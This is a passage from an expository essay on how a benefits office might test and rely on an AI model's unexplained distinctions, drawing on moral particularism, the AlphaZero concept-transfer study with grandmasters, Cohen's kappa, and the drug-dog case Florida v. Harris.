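In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), the philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued that particularism can't explain how anyone learns moral words. People hear "right" applied to a limited number of acts and then apply it to new ones, often agreeing with each other. They could not do this if right acts had nothing in common, because a learner would have nothing to carry over to new cases. A learnable concept must therefore have a pattern, even if nobody has stated it.

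Particularists can reply that perhaps only someone who already has the moral concept can see the shared feature. On this view, people learn to recognise cruelty from examples, but no neutral description would pick out every cruel act and nothing else.

The argument from learning is persuasive when a model repeats its verdicts and extends them to new files, because something in the model must separate the files it excuses from the ones it refuses. But the pattern may be spread over billions of numbers, where a reviewer can't use it. The distinction may also be unsound, since people can learn prejudices from examples as easily as virtues. The argument is still a reason to test whether someone else can learn the pattern, even if the model can't state it.

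Another reply is that Mansfield's advice protects the governor from embarrassment but gives the losing side no reasons to dispute. Even if the unspoken distinction is sound, a town applicant who hears only that the model considers their case different from a villager's can't show that it has the facts wrong or gives them too much weight, and the next applicant can't hold the office to a reason it never gave.

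Under this reply, the office can still consider a distinction it cannot explain. An unexplained difference is a good reason to review a refusal but a poor reason to refuse someone, because the applicant would be harmed by any mistake and could not show that one had been made.

### Teaching the distinction by example

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to teach some of the world's best chess players ideas from a chess program without putting the ideas into words. The program, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, taught itself chess and plays better than any human. In one position, most players would use a rook to continue an attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen so it can regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps its advantage.

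The researchers searched for such ideas in AlphaZero's activations by comparing the line of play it chose with lines it had considered but rated lower. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of a worse one. A concept is a list of numbers v for which v·z⁺ₜ is higher than v·z⁻ₜ at each step, so v measures something that the chosen line has more of. (For ideas about avoiding something, the comparison is reversed.) Among such lists, the researchers favored those with small entries, most of them zero, to remove irrelevant information.

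To find out which concepts were teachable, the team trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each one. The weaker version improved much more than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The team also discarded concepts it could represent just as well using positions from human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in the human test. They solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves for those puzzles, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept. The table shows how many puzzles they solved the way AlphaZero did.

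| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's moves | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. Some of the gain could be luck, because there were so few players and puzzles. Studying AlphaZero's moves may also have simply prompted the players to look for surprising ones, and there was no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated moves.

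A strong program may not organise the game as people do, which could be one reason words were hard to find. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined another chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

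The benefits office could give one group of officials 20 files with the model's verdicts, chosen to illustrate the unexplained difference. A second group would get 20 unrelated files with verdicts, which would provide the comparison that the chess study lacked. Both groups would then predict the model's verdicts on new files. If the first group does better, its members have learned the pattern.

Examples can also pass the brevity test that the office applies to written principles. Identifying 20 of the 400 files takes about 111 bits, and giving their verdicts takes another 20. If a colleague could then correctly infer all but 20 of the other 380 verdicts, listing the exceptions would take about 118 bits. The total is 249 bits, well below the 400 needed to send every verdict.

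Teaching by example works best when the learners already know the subject well and someone can check that the lesson is worth learning. Grandmasters know chess well and can play out AlphaZero's plan to see whether it wins. Officials who learn to predict the benefits model's decisions may only have learned to reproduce its bias.

### Contrasting cases and new words

A set of contrasting cases can be more informative than a random collection of examples. Three variations on Evan's dilemma are enough to isolate three different factors. The method works when a tester can change one feature without changing the others, which is easier with a delivery date than with the tone of a letter.

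Suppose the model regularly excuses some late applicants and refuses others whose letters seem to give the same excuse. The office could have the model make the smallest change to each letter that would reverse the verdict, then run the rewritten letters and keep those that do reverse it. An official who compares them might notice that the successful letters mention what the applicant had tried to do before the deadline. The official has then stated the distinction that the model couldn't, and the office can test it like any other principle.

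Even if nobody finds words for the distinction, a refused applicant can use the contrasting cases to argue that their letter is closer to one the office excused than to one it refused. Lawyers argue from precedents in this way, often before anyone has settled the exact rule.

Officials may also recognise the resemblance between the successful letters without being able to describe it. They could invent a word for it. Schut and colleagues point out that a truly new concept may need a new term, because existing words will make it sound familiar. People learn many ordinary words, such as "sarcastic", mostly from examples.

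Suppose the officials call these letters "stranded". To find out whether the word has a stable meaning, two of them can learn it from the same examples and then sort new letters separately. The share of letters on which they agree is misleading if stranded letters are rare. If each official applies the word to 10% of the letters at random, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the agreement observed and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

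κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

If coders would agree 82% of the time by chance, agreement of 89% would give a kappa of (0.89 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.39, which is poor. When Cushman and colleagues had two coders sort people's justifications, the coders agreed 89% of the time on whether a justification was sufficient, for a kappa of 0.77, which counts as excellent. They also agreed 89% of the time on whether someone had offered a principle that didn't fit, but the kappa was only 0.32 because people rarely offered one.

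A high kappa score means that officials agree on which letters count as "stranded", but it doesn't establish that those letters deserve to succeed. A new term is useful to colleagues who handle such cases every day. It does little for an applicant unless the office publishes the examples that define it.

### Relying on a track record

American courts let the police act on a drug dog's unexplained judgment if the dog has proved reliable. In 2006 William Wheetley, a police officer in Florida, stopped Clayton Harris's truck because its licence plate had expired. Wheetley's dog, Aldo, signalled that he smelled drugs at the driver's door. Wheetley searched the truck and found ingredients for making methamphetamine, but none of the drugs that Aldo could detect. At a later stop Aldo signalled again, and Wheetley found nothing of interest. Florida's highest court held that the police must always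 produce a range of evidence about a dog, including records of its mistakes on patrol.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). Justice Kagan explained that controlled tests are a better measure than patrol records, because the testers know where they have hidden the drugs. On patrol, officers rarely learn about drugs that a dog missed. A dog that signals at a car with no drugs in it may also be correctly smelling drugs that were there earlier. A certificate or recent training can therefore be enough reason to trust a dog's signal, but the defendant must have a chance to challenge this evidence, for example by arguing that the tests were too easy or that the officer gave the dog a cue.

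The benefits office can apply the same safeguards to its model by using test files whose answers it knows, hiding those answers from whoever words the requests, and letting a welfare rights adviser challenge the results. A useful record also needs a fair number of tests. A model that is right only 90% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 29 independent cases right in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), so a shorter run of successes would not rule out a 10% error rate.

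The comparison with dogs supports only a limited use of the model's unexplained judgments. A dog's signal allows the police to search a truck, which requires only a fair probability of finding something, and the search then shows what is inside. A refusal of benefits is not followed by any such check. An unexplained distinction could be a reason for an official to phone an applicant or request a document, but not for the office to decide the application.

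A track record is hardest to obtain where it would be most useful, because late applications don't come with known right answers. The office could compare the model's verdicts with those of experienced officials or appeal tribunals, but whenever the model noticed a distinction that people had missed, the comparison would count it as a mistake. Files with obvious answers, such as those containing a hospital letter, would show only that the model handles easy cases. A record of reviewers approving the model's stated principles would not help much either, because those principles may be better or worse than the ones it can't state.

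The office can build a track record for the factual part of a judgment. If the model seems to infer that certain notices came late, the office can compare 100 of those inferences with postal records. If they match well, the office has reason to trust the model about postal delays, but not about whether a delay should excuse a late application.
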